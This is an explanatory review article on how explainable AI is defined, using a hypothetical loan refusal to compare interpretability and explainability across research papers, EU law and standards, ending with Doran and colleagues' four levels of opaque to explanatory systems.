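# Definitions and Levels of Explainable AI

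## What is being asked when an AI system is asked to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to help people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs. In the 1970s, researchers built medical programs that could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Interest rose again in the 2010s, by which time institutions were making credit and criminal sentencing decisions with the help of programs whose rules nobody had written by hand. Researchers describe the systems they want as interpretable, explainable, transparent or comprehensible, but disagree on what these words mean. This is partly because "Explain this decision" can mean several different questions, and the person asking may be the engineer who built the system or a bank customer who was refused credit.

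### A loan application and some vocabulary

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her application form records an income of 30 thousand a year, a debt ratio of 0.5 (half her income goes on repaying debts), two missed payments, and her postcode. An AI system processes the form and returns a refusal.

The *model* is the part of the system that turns the form into a decision, and each of the four entries on the form is an *input feature*. A model contains numbers, called *weights*, that determine how much each feature counts towards the output. In machine learning, a procedure called *training* sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It goes through the records of earlier borrowers repeatedly, adjusting the weights until the model's outputs come close to what those borrowers did. A *neural network* is a model whose weights are arranged in layers, with each layer combining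 the results of the one before, so most weights don't correspond to any single feature.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a loan-risk system with inputs such as income, age and home address to show where people stop understanding a system. Developers choose the type of model, the training procedure and the data, but not the weights. They can usually look up the weights, but in a large network these interact nonlinearly, so even someone who has read them all can hardly predict what the model will do with a new applicant.

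### Separate questions, separate answers

According to *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposed framework for describing how explanations come about, a refused loan applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the decision was fair, and what she could change to get a different one. A bank inspector would also want to know how the model treats applicants in general.

The inspector's question is *global* because it concerns the model's behaviour over all applicants. A suitable answer might rank the features by overall importance or set out rules that the model follows. "Why did it refuse me?" is *local* because it concerns one output. A common kind of answer is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to that output. Global and local answers can differ. Postcode might hardly matter across all the bank's customers but still decide the outcome for somebody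 whose score is right at the cut-off.

Even the local "why" is ambiguous. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation, and its main finding is that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, often without stating the alternative. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her rather than lending her a smaller sum, why a neighbour on the same salary got the money and she didn't, or why the bank lent to her two years ago but not now. If she missed both payments last winter, that is a good answer to the last question, but it doesn't explain the neighbour's loan if the neighbour missed two as well.

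A *counterfactual* explanation states what the output would have been had an input been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives it an exact form: the model returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …); if *V* had instead had the values (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …), with every other variable constant, the model would have returned *p*′. For example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible, but Wachter and her co-authors concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some variables are hard for a person to change, and that several alternatives may be more useful than one.

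Part of the appeal of such a counterfactual is that it claims rather little. It describes how the model's output depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally or how borrowers behave. It is true of the model whether or not people earning £45,000 repay more reliably than people earning £30,000.

Miller, following earlier work, distinguishes justifying a decision, which means giving reasons why it is good, from explaining how the system actually reached it. The bank could justify refusing the invented applicant by pointing to her two missed payments, even if the model had refused her because of her postcode. An accurate explanation may also reveal that a decision was indefensible. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of how lay people judge explanations, includes a scenario in which a bank refuses a renovation loan to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree.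 The bank's system gives her credit score and financial history as the basis, but Jane still wonders whether the reason was her age or her retirement.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, made a table matching explanation methods to the questions they can answer, and used the resulting questions in interviews with 20 designers at IBM. Overall feature importance answers "how does it work?", feature attributions for a single case answer "why?", and counterfactual methods answer what the researchers call "how to be that", meaning what would have to change for a different result. They also add the question of how much can change while the result stays the same, which a successful borrower might ask before switching jobs. The table lists no method for "was this right?", and it is hard to see how any method could answer that, because the answer needs a standard from outside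 the model, such as discrimination law or the bank's own lending policy.

People do not reliably keep these questions apart. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine lay people about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit, and showed them three kinds of explanation one at a time. For each, the participants had to say:

- which three features had mattered most;
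- whether a given feature had helped or hurt;
- which way the score would move if that feature rose;
- what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50.

No single explanation answered all four questions, and the participants rarely concluded that an answer was missing. Seven of the nine assumed that the features named in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. That does not follow, because a counterfactual identifies a small change that would alter the outcome, not how much each feature contributed to the original score. One participant, looking at feature attributions, reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and therefore needed raising. In the invented loan form, a debt ratio of 0.5 presumably counts against the applicant, so this reasoning would lead her to borrow more. Nine people are too few to tell how common such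 mistakes are, although the researchers stopped at nine because the later interviews had produced little new information.

### Models that people can follow, and explanations that come afterwards

A developer can make an AI system explainable in two ways. One is to build a model simple enough for a person to follow directly. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and then use another method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of it. Zednik describes this as a choice between avoiding the black-box problem and solving it.

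When the model is a short formula, arithmetic is enough to answer the global, local and counterfactual questions. The weights show what counts in general, the applicant's own figures show what counted for her, and changing a figure and recalculating gives a counterfactual. A post-hoc method usually answers fewer of these questions, and it adds a separate explanation that may not match the model. Suppose the bank has a large neural network and trains a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate it. The tree is easy to read, but Liao and colleagues note that such an approximation may not cover certain cases. In those cases, the bank would be giving the applicant reasons that its network never used.

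The case for post-hoc methods is that they can work on a model that is already in use and too complicated to follow, or one that its owner will not disclose. A counterfactual explanation like Wachter's, for example, does not require anyone to inspect the model's internals.

### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system and apply them to several cases, including a loan application. Four kinds of people matter most here.

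Developers need to know in detail how the model works so they can improve it, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) prioritizes technically faithful, fine-grained explanations for them. Expert users, such as loan officers, know lending but may know nothing about neural networks. They must decide how to interpret the system's result in the case they are handling. A person refused a loan wants to understand why, and to contest the decision or do better next time. Regulators want to establish that the system as a whole complies with the law on privacy, discrimination and fraud, which an explanation of one refusal cannot show, however detailed it is.

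A printout of the network's weights might help the developer but would be worthless to a loan applicant. The applicant might find the advice "Reduce your debts" helpful, but it gives the regulator nothing to inspect. These interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the system too well, in case they learn to game it.

Courts faced the same problem in an Austrian dispute. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked for the logic behind the assessment. The firm claimed trade secrecy, and the information it did give her suggested instead that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, along with much else.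 The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, but that it might suffice to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it she may see.

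So the customer may get something close to a counterfactual, while the official gets the details of how the system works. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law, contained no legally binding right to explanation. The Court has now held that people subject to automated decisions do have a genuine right to an explanation, and the form it suggests resembles the one Wachter and colleagues proposed.

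The division by audience is only a rough guide. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study in which people took different roles' viewpoints at different times, including roles other than their own. The study also found a need for both global and local explanations. A loan officer who has seen three strange refusals in a morning, for example, will start asking a developer's questions. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to tell whether an explanation is useful to a lay person, so developers may misjudge what other audiences need.

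### Four refusals

Suppose the applicant sends the same form to four lenders, each using a different system, and all four refuse her. What she receives besides the refusal depends on the system. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) provides a scheme that covers each case.

- **Opaque system.** She receives the word "refused" and nothing more; an opaque system gives its user an output and no view of how it reached that output.
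- **Interpretable system.** The lender uses a short formula and shows it to her; an interpretable system is one whose mapping from inputs to outputs a user can see, study and understand.
- **Comprehensible system.** She receives "refused" with a few words beside it, "debt ratio, missed payments"; a comprehensible system emits symbols of this kind along with its output, and the user must build an explanation from them, while the inner workings may stay hidden.
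- **Explanatory system.** She receives an account of how her debts and her missed payments, taken together under the lender's rules, lead to a refusal; an explanatory system, which Doran and his co-authors call "truly explainable", itself produces a line of reasoning for its output.

If she can do the arithmetic, she can use the formula to work out how far her debt ratio would have to fall. The words "debt ratio, missed payments" give her some idea of the reason, but they don't include a figure to aim for or show whether her postcode played a part. The reasoned account is the easiest of the four to read, but she cannot tell from it alone whether the system decided that way.

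## How interpretability and explainability are defined and told apart

The lender with the short formula gives the applicant everything she needs to recompute her refusal, but no written reason for it. Most researchers would call that lender's system interpretable. Whether it is also explainable depends on the definition used, since some definitions treat the two words as synonyms and others distinguish them in different ways.

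Zhong found three positions in the literature and no consensus. Some researchers put interpretability first and think that a model is explainable by default if people can see how it works. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models give no valid explanation. The rest use the two terms interchangeably.

### Two words for one property

Miller writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'," and, following the computer scientists Biran and Cotton, defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He distinguishes both from *explanation*, which one party gives to another. Explanation is only one way to reach understanding, since a developer can also build a system whose decisions are easier to follow. The lender's formula, for example, is fairly understandable even though nobody has explained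 it.

In a commonly used definition, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, object that this doesn't specify what "understandable" means. They found two other types of definition in the literature. Under formal definitions, a system is interpretable if someone can prove that the relation between its inputs and outputs is correct, but such a proof may not help the person reading the output. The other type treats interpretability as a property that can't be measured directly, so researchers can only vary things that probably affect it, such as the number of features in a model, and observe how people cope.

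The objection about "understandable" applies to almost every definition that follows, because nearly all of them use that word or a close relative.

### The model itself, or a second model beside it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats interpretability as a matter of how a model is built. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible, because what helps in one field is useless in another, but says that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form". For example, a bank might require that another missed payment never improve an applicant's score, or that each feature add or subtract its own amount without interacting with the rest. It might also limit the number of features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. These constraints can be light or heavy, so Rudin describes a spectrum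 that ends with models in which a person understands how all the variables work together.

Rudin says researchers most often use "explanation" to mean a separate model, built afterwards, that reproduces most of what a black box does. Rudin objects to this use of the word because the second model may reach the same outputs from different features. For example, a black box might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race could match those predictions fairly well and give the impression that the black box predicts a man will be rearrested because he is black, although it never used race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe patterns in the predictions rather than how the black box calculated them. This objection is part of a larger argument for using interpretable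 models wherever the stakes are high.

The proposed name change seems sensible for copies but fits other methods less well. A counterfactual found by running altered forms through the bank's own network involves no second model, and if the search is done properly, the result is true of the network.

Markus and colleagues also separate the model from what comes afterwards, but they use "explainable" as the umbrella term for both. A system is explainable, on their definition, if its model is interpretable by itself, or if it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. They then split each requirement in two:

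- An interpretable explanation is *clear*, giving a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases, and *parsimonious*, meaning compact.
- A faithful explanation is *complete*, containing enough information to compute the output, and *sound*, meaning true of the model.

This definition is easier to check than a general appeal to understanding, and it is strict. The lender that sends "debt ratio, missed payments" with its refusal has given a short explanation, but nobody could compute the decision from those words. Taken literally, the definition excludes that lender's system and would exclude most short explanations that banks could plausibly send to customers.

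Markus and colleagues see no practical need for the distinction Doran and colleagues make between interpretable and comprehensible systems. They argue that hidden inner workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe the model, and that fidelity already covers this. That is true for someone who can measure fidelity, but the applicant can't, so it still matters to her whether she can see the formula or has to take the lender's word for it.

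### Being understandable, or doing the explaining

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and criticized the "interchangeable misuse" of the two words. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. A formula on a sheet of paper can be interpretable in this sense. They define explainability as an active characteristic, which covers anything a model does with the intent of clarifying its internal functions, such as when the fourth lender's system writes the applicant an account of its reasoning.

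They base their definition of explainability on a dictionary entry, which describes an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. Which details to give and whether those details make anything clear both depend on the audience, so they include the audience in their definition. They define explainability as the details and reasons a model produces to make its workings easy for a particular audience to understand.

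Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not keep to the passive/active contrast. In the same glossary they define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which is hard to describe as passive. Calling explainability active is also a problem. When a bank's analyst runs an attribution tool on a finished network, the analyst and the tool produce the explanation, and the network itself is unchanged.

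*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) defines a system as interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled user to see how the output came from the input, without any explanation from the system. A system is explainable if its output comes with something automatically generated that has "the syntactic form of an explanation". The paper's example is a linear regression, a weighted sum, that predicts a country's future population from past figures. The regression is interpretable but not explainable on its own, because the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. It becomes explainable when someone adds a method that communicates the relevant weights intelligibly.

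Syntactic form is an easy requirement to meet. "We refused you because of your debts" has the form of an explanation whatever the system did. Gyevnar and colleagues address this separately from their definition of explainability, listing accuracy among the things an explainable system *should* offer, along with relevance and a clearly defined audience. Quoting only the definition would therefore leave out accuracy.

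Zhong's own definitions apply the distinction to people rather than systems. Interpreting means making sense of information one receives, and explaining means putting together an account for someone else. For example, an analyst at the bank interprets the model and explains it in a letter to the applicant. The applicant then has to interpret the letter, and may take it in a way the analyst didn't intend, even if the analyst interpreted the model correctly.

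### How the model works, or how the world works

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the two terms using a model written as *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), with input *x* and learned parameters θ. Interpretability concerns whether a person can understand, at least approximately, what *f* or its parts do and how the output depends on *x* and θ. Explainability concerns whether a person who understands this can also connect the learned θ to existing knowledge of the subject.

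Newton's law of gravity illustrates the difference. Its form is just as easy to follow if the gravitational constant has the wrong value, so the value doesn't affect interpretability. Likewise, anyone can follow the loan formula whether it subtracts 2 points or 20 for each missed payment. Explaining that number, in the physicists' sense, would mean relating it to what lenders know about missed payments and default.

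Gambhir and colleagues go through the possible combinations:

- **Interpretable and explainable.** Newtonian gravity is the standard case, and shallow decision trees and simple linear models may qualify.
- **Interpretable only.** This is fairly common. Researchers can inspect the small visual patterns that an image-recognition network has learned, and still be unable to match them to anything physically meaningful.
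- **Explainable only.** In general no such model exists, because a person has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before tying it to knowledge of the subject.
- **Neither.** They put common proprietary language models here, and also AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The last group is the least convincing. It includes language models because users have no access to them, but that depends on companies' disclosure policies and would not apply to a model with published weights. It also includes AlphaFold, although Gambhir and colleagues note that AlphaFold relies on the known biochemical regularity that parts of a protein lying close together have correlated histories of mutation. They count this as knowledge that helps explain its predictions, so by their own reasoning AlphaFold should be partly explainable, and therefore partly interpretable.

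Gambhir and colleagues also use "explanation" in the opposite sense to Rudin. Rudin specifies that an "explanation" of a black box is about how the model works, not how the world works. For Gambhir and colleagues, an account of the model alone is only an interpretation. The counterfactual "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is a standard example of an explanation in XAI, but it would hardly count as one for a physicist because it makes no claim about how borrowers behave.

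Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reverse the order in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. They argue that four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science all apply to networks: deducing an event from a law and the facts, showing that a statistical law made it likely, tracing the causal processes behind it, and describing the parts of a mechanism and what each does. Under the first account, the network's equations and the four entries on the applicant's form together entail the refusal. If a bigger network replaces one premise with a thousand, the argument takes longer to read but is still valid.

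Complexity makes explanations harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Interpretation can be *total* or *partial*, *global* or *local*, and *approximative* or *isomorphic*. For example, a developer who replaces the network's million-step calculation with a small decision tree that gives roughly the same answers is making an approximative interpretation. On this view, a model's accuracy doesn't trade off against its explainability, though it may trade off against how easily people understand the explanation.

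This is consistent, and it has the merit of using "explanation" as philosophers of science have for decades. But it makes explainability very easy to achieve. A lender that sent the applicant a printout of every weight and multiplication would have explained its decision in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a complex formula is not a sufficiently intelligible answer to a customer. Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, points out that "interpretability" has its own connotations in computer science, which need not match those in philosophy or ordinary language.

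### What official documents say

Standards bodies have not settled what the two terms mean, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses their usual meanings. Its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023, describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. NIST links explainability to how a system made a decision and interpretability to why. Gambhir and colleagues instead use interpretability to refer to the mechanism.

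ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. This is less demanding than a definition that requires disclosing the mechanism. For a loan decision, "debt ratio, missed payments" could be enough, provided those were the important factors.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the words "interpret" and "explanation" in setting out legal duties but defines neither. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include systems that score people's credit, to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.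 In credit scoring, then, the bank interprets the system's output, while the customer has a right to an explanation of the whole decision, including whatever the bank's staff contributed. As Zhong notes, neither the Act nor the EU's data-protection law requires the same kind of explanation for every output.

Gyevnar and colleagues, who studied the Act while it was still a draft, think lawyers and XAI researchers want transparency for different reasons. In law, transparency is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable when a system causes harm, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as a technical property worth having for itself. Gyevnar and colleagues warn computer scientists against reading the Act's requirements as engineering instructions, because a method's output would then look like legal compliance when it may be only part of what the law requires.

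### One formula, several verdicts

Applying the definitions to the same system shows their practical effect. The second lender's formula multiplies each of the four entries on the form by a weight, adds the results and rejects any applicant whose total is below a cut-off. The lender gives the applicant only the formula.

| Whose definition | Is the formula interpretable? | Is it explainable? |
|---|---|---|
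| Miller | Yes, if she can follow the arithmetic | Yes, since the words mean the same |
| Rudin | Yes, as a short sum of a few features | It serves as its own explanation |
| Markus and colleagues | Yes | Yes, because an interpretable model counts as explainable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yes | Doubtful, because the formula does no explaining |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Yes, to a reasonably skilled user | No, until someone adds a method that communicates the weights |
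| Gambhir and colleagues | Yes | As far as knowledge of lending accounts for the weights |
| NIST | Only if she knows what the score means for the lender's purpose | Yes, because it shows the mechanism |

The papers mostly agree in the middle column but disagree in the right-hand one. The clearest disagreement is between Markus and colleagues, who would call the formula explainable, and Gyevnar and colleagues, who would not. They agree on every fact about the formula and differ only on whether an explainable system has to produce an explanation or merely leave nothing to explain.

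The classifications change if the lender replaces the formula with a large network and attaches a tool that prints a feature attribution with each decision. Under Gyevnar and colleagues' definition, the system is now explainable, although the applicant knows less about the calculation than she did before. Under Markus and colleagues' definition, it is explainable only if the attribution is faithful. Faithfulness includes completeness, and a list of four numbers about a large network is probably not complete. Rudin would call the attribution a summary of trends in the network's predictions. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the network was explainable before the lender attached the tool. A bank that advertises for "an explainable credit model" could therefore receive bids for either system, each supported by a published definition.

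### What people in the field mean

Published definitions may be a poor guide to how people use the terms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database in December 2019 for publications with the field's terms in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They found interest in interpretable models over the years they covered, but techniques to explain models became a widespread concern only from 2017. A search of this kind doesn't show what authors meant by the words they chose.

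In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among other questions, they asked each specialist to define interpretability and explainability and say how the two differ. Ten of the specialists worked in industry and five at universities, across nine countries, and most had two to six years' experience. The interviews took place over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024.

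Ten of the 15 people tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any particular output. Ten also tied explainability to a model's output or decision, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one of them put it. This is close to Rudin's division between the model and what comes afterwards, and almost the reverse of NIST's. Yet seven of the 15 said that people could use the words interchangeably, and those seven must include at least two of the ten who tied interpretability to the model itself.

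Dhaini and colleagues report that the practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than the academics did. If that is right, the confusion may come more from the literature than from the people applying it. But the comparison includes only five or six academics (the paper counts the industry group as ten in one place and nine in another). Of the 94 experts the researchers approached, 14 agreed to take part, and a fifteenth came through a referral. People who accept an invitation to discuss explainability may care about its vocabulary more than most. The participants all received the questions beforehand, and they all worked with language, so a survey of credit modellers could produce different results. Dhaini and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as measures of the wider field.

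Most of the interviewees wanted common definitions, and some named ambiguous terminology as one of several obstacles to using these methods at work. This is evidence that the ambiguity is a nuisance, but none of the reported answers describes a project that failed, or a customer who received the wrong information, because two people defined a word differently.

### Whether the words are worth defining

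Computer scientist Zachary Lipton was early to question whether interpretability is a single concept. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he calls it "both important and slippery" and argues that people want interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, including trust, fairness and learning about cause and effect. The properties said to make a model interpretable also vary. Some concern seeing how the model works, others concern getting useful explanations afterwards, and a system can have either kind without the other. People, for example, can give reasons for their decisions without being able to inspect their own brains. Lipton therefore questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, because it leaves "interpretable" undefined. He wants researchers to say which property they mean and why it matters.

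The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing first that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without one, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as having few weights, captures interpretability. Pedeferri (2021), who summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists some possible answers to what a person is supposed to understand, including the prediction, the workings that produced it, and the reasons that justify it. Understanding one of these doesn't guarantee understanding the others. For example, the path an input takes through a neural network causes the output but doesn't justify it, much as describing someone's firing neurons would be a poor answer to why she believes something.

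Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Calling its absence "the black box problem" treats the lack of one possible solution as the problem itself, which makes the alternatives harder to see. For example, a regulator who suspects a lender of discriminating against women can compare how often it refuses men and women with similar finances, without looking inside the model.

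Comparing refusal rates works well for the regulator. It helps the applicant much less, because it can't tell her whether her postcode decided her own case. For her, some account of the individual decision is very nearly the goal itself. Erasmus and colleagues also reply that the existence of other solutions does not show that the word is useless. Krishnan accepts much of this and, according to Pedeferri's summary, makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

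A more constructive response is to choose one notion and define the rest from it. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already argued that strategies for explaining AI lack a well-defined goal until someone says what it is to understand a model or a decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes up the idea and answers Krishnan with three short definitions:

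- A model is *interpretable* for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- It is *transparent* to a stakeholder under exactly the same condition.
- It is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an XAI method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

According to Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. An explanation is information about the causal patterns that led to the event, and to grasp it she has to accept it and be able to use it. For example, an applicant who is told that her debt ratio counted against her has grasped something if she can work out that paying off a loan would help, but not if she can only repeat the phrase.

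Fleisher also uses this account to defend post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics point out that a method's simple model computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different answers, so they conclude that it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists constantly learn from models that are false in known ways. A student of Newtonian mechanics understands, to some degree, why objects fall, even though general relativity is more accurate. People might likewise learn something about a bank's network from a simple model that is inaccurate in places.

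The comparison with Newton's theory is only partly fair, because physicists know roughly where that theory stops working, while a bank's customer has no idea where the bank's approximation does. Fleisher requires the simple model to be highly faithful. Where a lender owes someone a justification, Fleisher also requires the reason it gives to be the one that actually determined the decision. If an applicant's postcode decided the outcome, an idealized explanation about income doesn't give her the justification she is owed, however much it teaches her about the network in general.

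The definitions only half answer Krishnan. They make the audience explicit and give all the terms a common root, but they also make "interpretable" and "transparent" exact synonyms, which loses the useful distinction between publishing a model and having people understand it. They also depend heavily on the phrase "to a sufficient degree", which leaves unclear what the degree must be sufficient for.

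Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, try to fill that gap by describing understanding in terms of what a person can do. They wanted an account that several disciplines could accept, that would suit different situations, that researchers could test, and that would show how understanding leads to goals such as fairness. They propose six groups of abilities, which in the loan case would look something like this:

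- **Recognizing** what an output means: the applicant knows that the letter is a refusal.
- **Assessing** whether it is adequate: she can tell if the decision was unreasonable or relied on something it shouldn't have.
- **Predicting** what the system will do: she can estimate its answer to a different form.
- **Intervening** to get a result: she can work back from an approval to the changes that would produce it, or a developer can alter the system itself.
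- **Explaining** the output: a loan officer can say what caused it, or describe how the parts of the system interact.
- **Designing** such a system: a developer can specify its parts and how they fit together. Training a black box does not count.

The abilities further down the list tend to be more demanding, but having one doesn't guarantee the others. Someone can describe how a model works without knowing enough about lending to judge whether its output was appropriate. Different people also need different abilities. In Speith and colleagues' example of a hiring system, a rejected candidate needs to assess whether the system used a protected characteristic against her. An auditor has to assess the system's statistics and predict whether it will keep treating groups fairly. A developer who finds that it treats groups unfairly must be able to intervene.

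This is the most useful of the proposals, mainly because people who disagree about the word "interpretable" can still agree on whether the applicant predicted the system's answer. Speith and colleagues accept that a person can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing anything about its parts. A broker who has sent hundreds of forms to the opaque lender, for example, may predict its decisions very well. Some researchers will dislike the consequence that the broker understands the system in one respect, even though the lender has disclosed nothing and the system is uninterpretable under every definition based on inner workings.

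Defining interpretability and explainability by the abilities they give people does not settle which ability a lender owes its customers. That is a legal and moral question, and here Krishnan seems right that the purpose has to come first. Researchers can probably work with rival definitions as long as each paper states its own, but in a contract or statute the definition determines what someone has to provide. A bank buying a credit model could avoid both terms by requiring that refused applicants be able to find a realistic change to their application that would reverse the decision, and then testing this with real applicants.

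## The four levels and how they relate

Doran, Schulz and Besold proposed their scheme of opaque, interpretable, comprehensible and explanatory systems in a short position paper that also responded to a complaint about vocabulary. Lipton had pointed out that machine learning papers used "interpretability" as if it were a mathematical term, although nobody had agreed on its meaning, and had called for better definitions. Doran and colleagues developed their ideas at a seminar on neural-symbolic computing, which tries to combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. The seminar's focus probably explains why they think a system must be able to reason about its decisions to be truly explainable.

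Some researchers offered the rules that a decision tree had learned as explanations, and others offered the captions and pictures that a vision system produced alongside its output. Doran and colleagues object that rules show how a system reached a decision but not why, and that captions and pictures leave a person to do the explaining.

### The corpus study

Before proposing definitions, they tried to measure how researchers used the words. They searched the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of NIPS (neural networks and machine learning), ACL (computational linguistics), ICCV and ECCV (computer vision) and COGSCI (cognitive science) for strings such as "explain", "explanation", "interpret" and "compreh". They adjusted the counts to make years and conferences comparable. They also looked for words that occurred unusually often within a 20-word window around a match. The abstract describes this as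 an analysis of paper titles, but few titles are 20 words long, so the counts presumably come from the full text.

The cognitive scientists used "explain" and "explanation" far more than the others. Doran and colleagues suggest this may be because cognitive science aims to explain the mind. Judging by the NIPS counts, there may have been some emphasis on explanation in 2008 and a slight rise in interest in 2016. The counts for "interpret" and "compreh" followed a similar pattern, so the paper leaves out their graphs.

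The neighbouring words differed more. In COGSCI papers they included "participant", "task" and "effect", while the other communities wrote about models and their own kinds of data. ACL authors tended to mention explanation near "features", "examples" and "words", and NIPS authors near "methods", "algorithms" and "results". Computer vision fell in between. Doran and colleagues concluded that researchers sometimes want to probe a system's mechanism, which they associate with interpretation, and sometimes want to know how a particular input led to its output, which they associate with comprehension.

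String matching is weak evidence for these distinctions. "Explain" also occurs in "explained variance", a statistical term, and "compreh" occurs in "comprehensive experiments" and in "reading comprehension", a standard test for language programs. More seriously, if all the search terms followed a similar pattern, the counts don't support attaching interpretation to mechanisms and comprehension to particular inputs rather than the reverse. The explanatory level doesn't come from the corpus.

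Even a keyword search with no false matches would not show what authors mean by "interpretability" and "explainability". *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), which includes its own keyword count, warns that other papers often use "interpretability" for what it calls explainability. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed saw explainability as the broader term, including those who said the words were interchangeable. A word count could hardly have revealed this. The four definitions are therefore best read as a proposal for how to use the words, whatever the corpus contains.

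### What each level requires

A system is *opaque* if the user cannot see the mechanisms that map its inputs to its outputs. Doran and colleagues compare it to an oracle that makes predictions without indicating how or why. They say a system can be opaque because the supplier that licenses it to a company keeps its workings secret, or because even inspecting it gives no insight into how it gets from input to output.

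The user of an *interpretable* system must be able not only to see but also to study and understand how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically, which takes some technical knowledge. With a regression model, such as the second lender's formula, she can compare the weights to see how much each feature matters. With a linear classifier, which divides the data along a boundary, she can see which side a case falls on. Decision trees are also interpretable, as is clustering (sorting data into groups) if the measure of similarity is interpretable. Doran and colleagues think most users are unlikely to find deep neural networks interpretable, because these may learn their own features and transform them nonlinearly.

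A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with its output, most often words but sometimes pictures. The user has to connect these symbols to the input with her own knowledge, much of it intuitive. In the paper's illustration, a system names the objects in a photograph and the user recognizes them as things often seen together in a factory. Users differ in how strict a connection between the objects they require, and some will accept almost any. A system is more comprehensible when the user can put the symbols together more easily. The paper's examples are t-SNE, which draws complicated data as a map with similar items close together, and pictures of what the units in an image-recognition network respond to.

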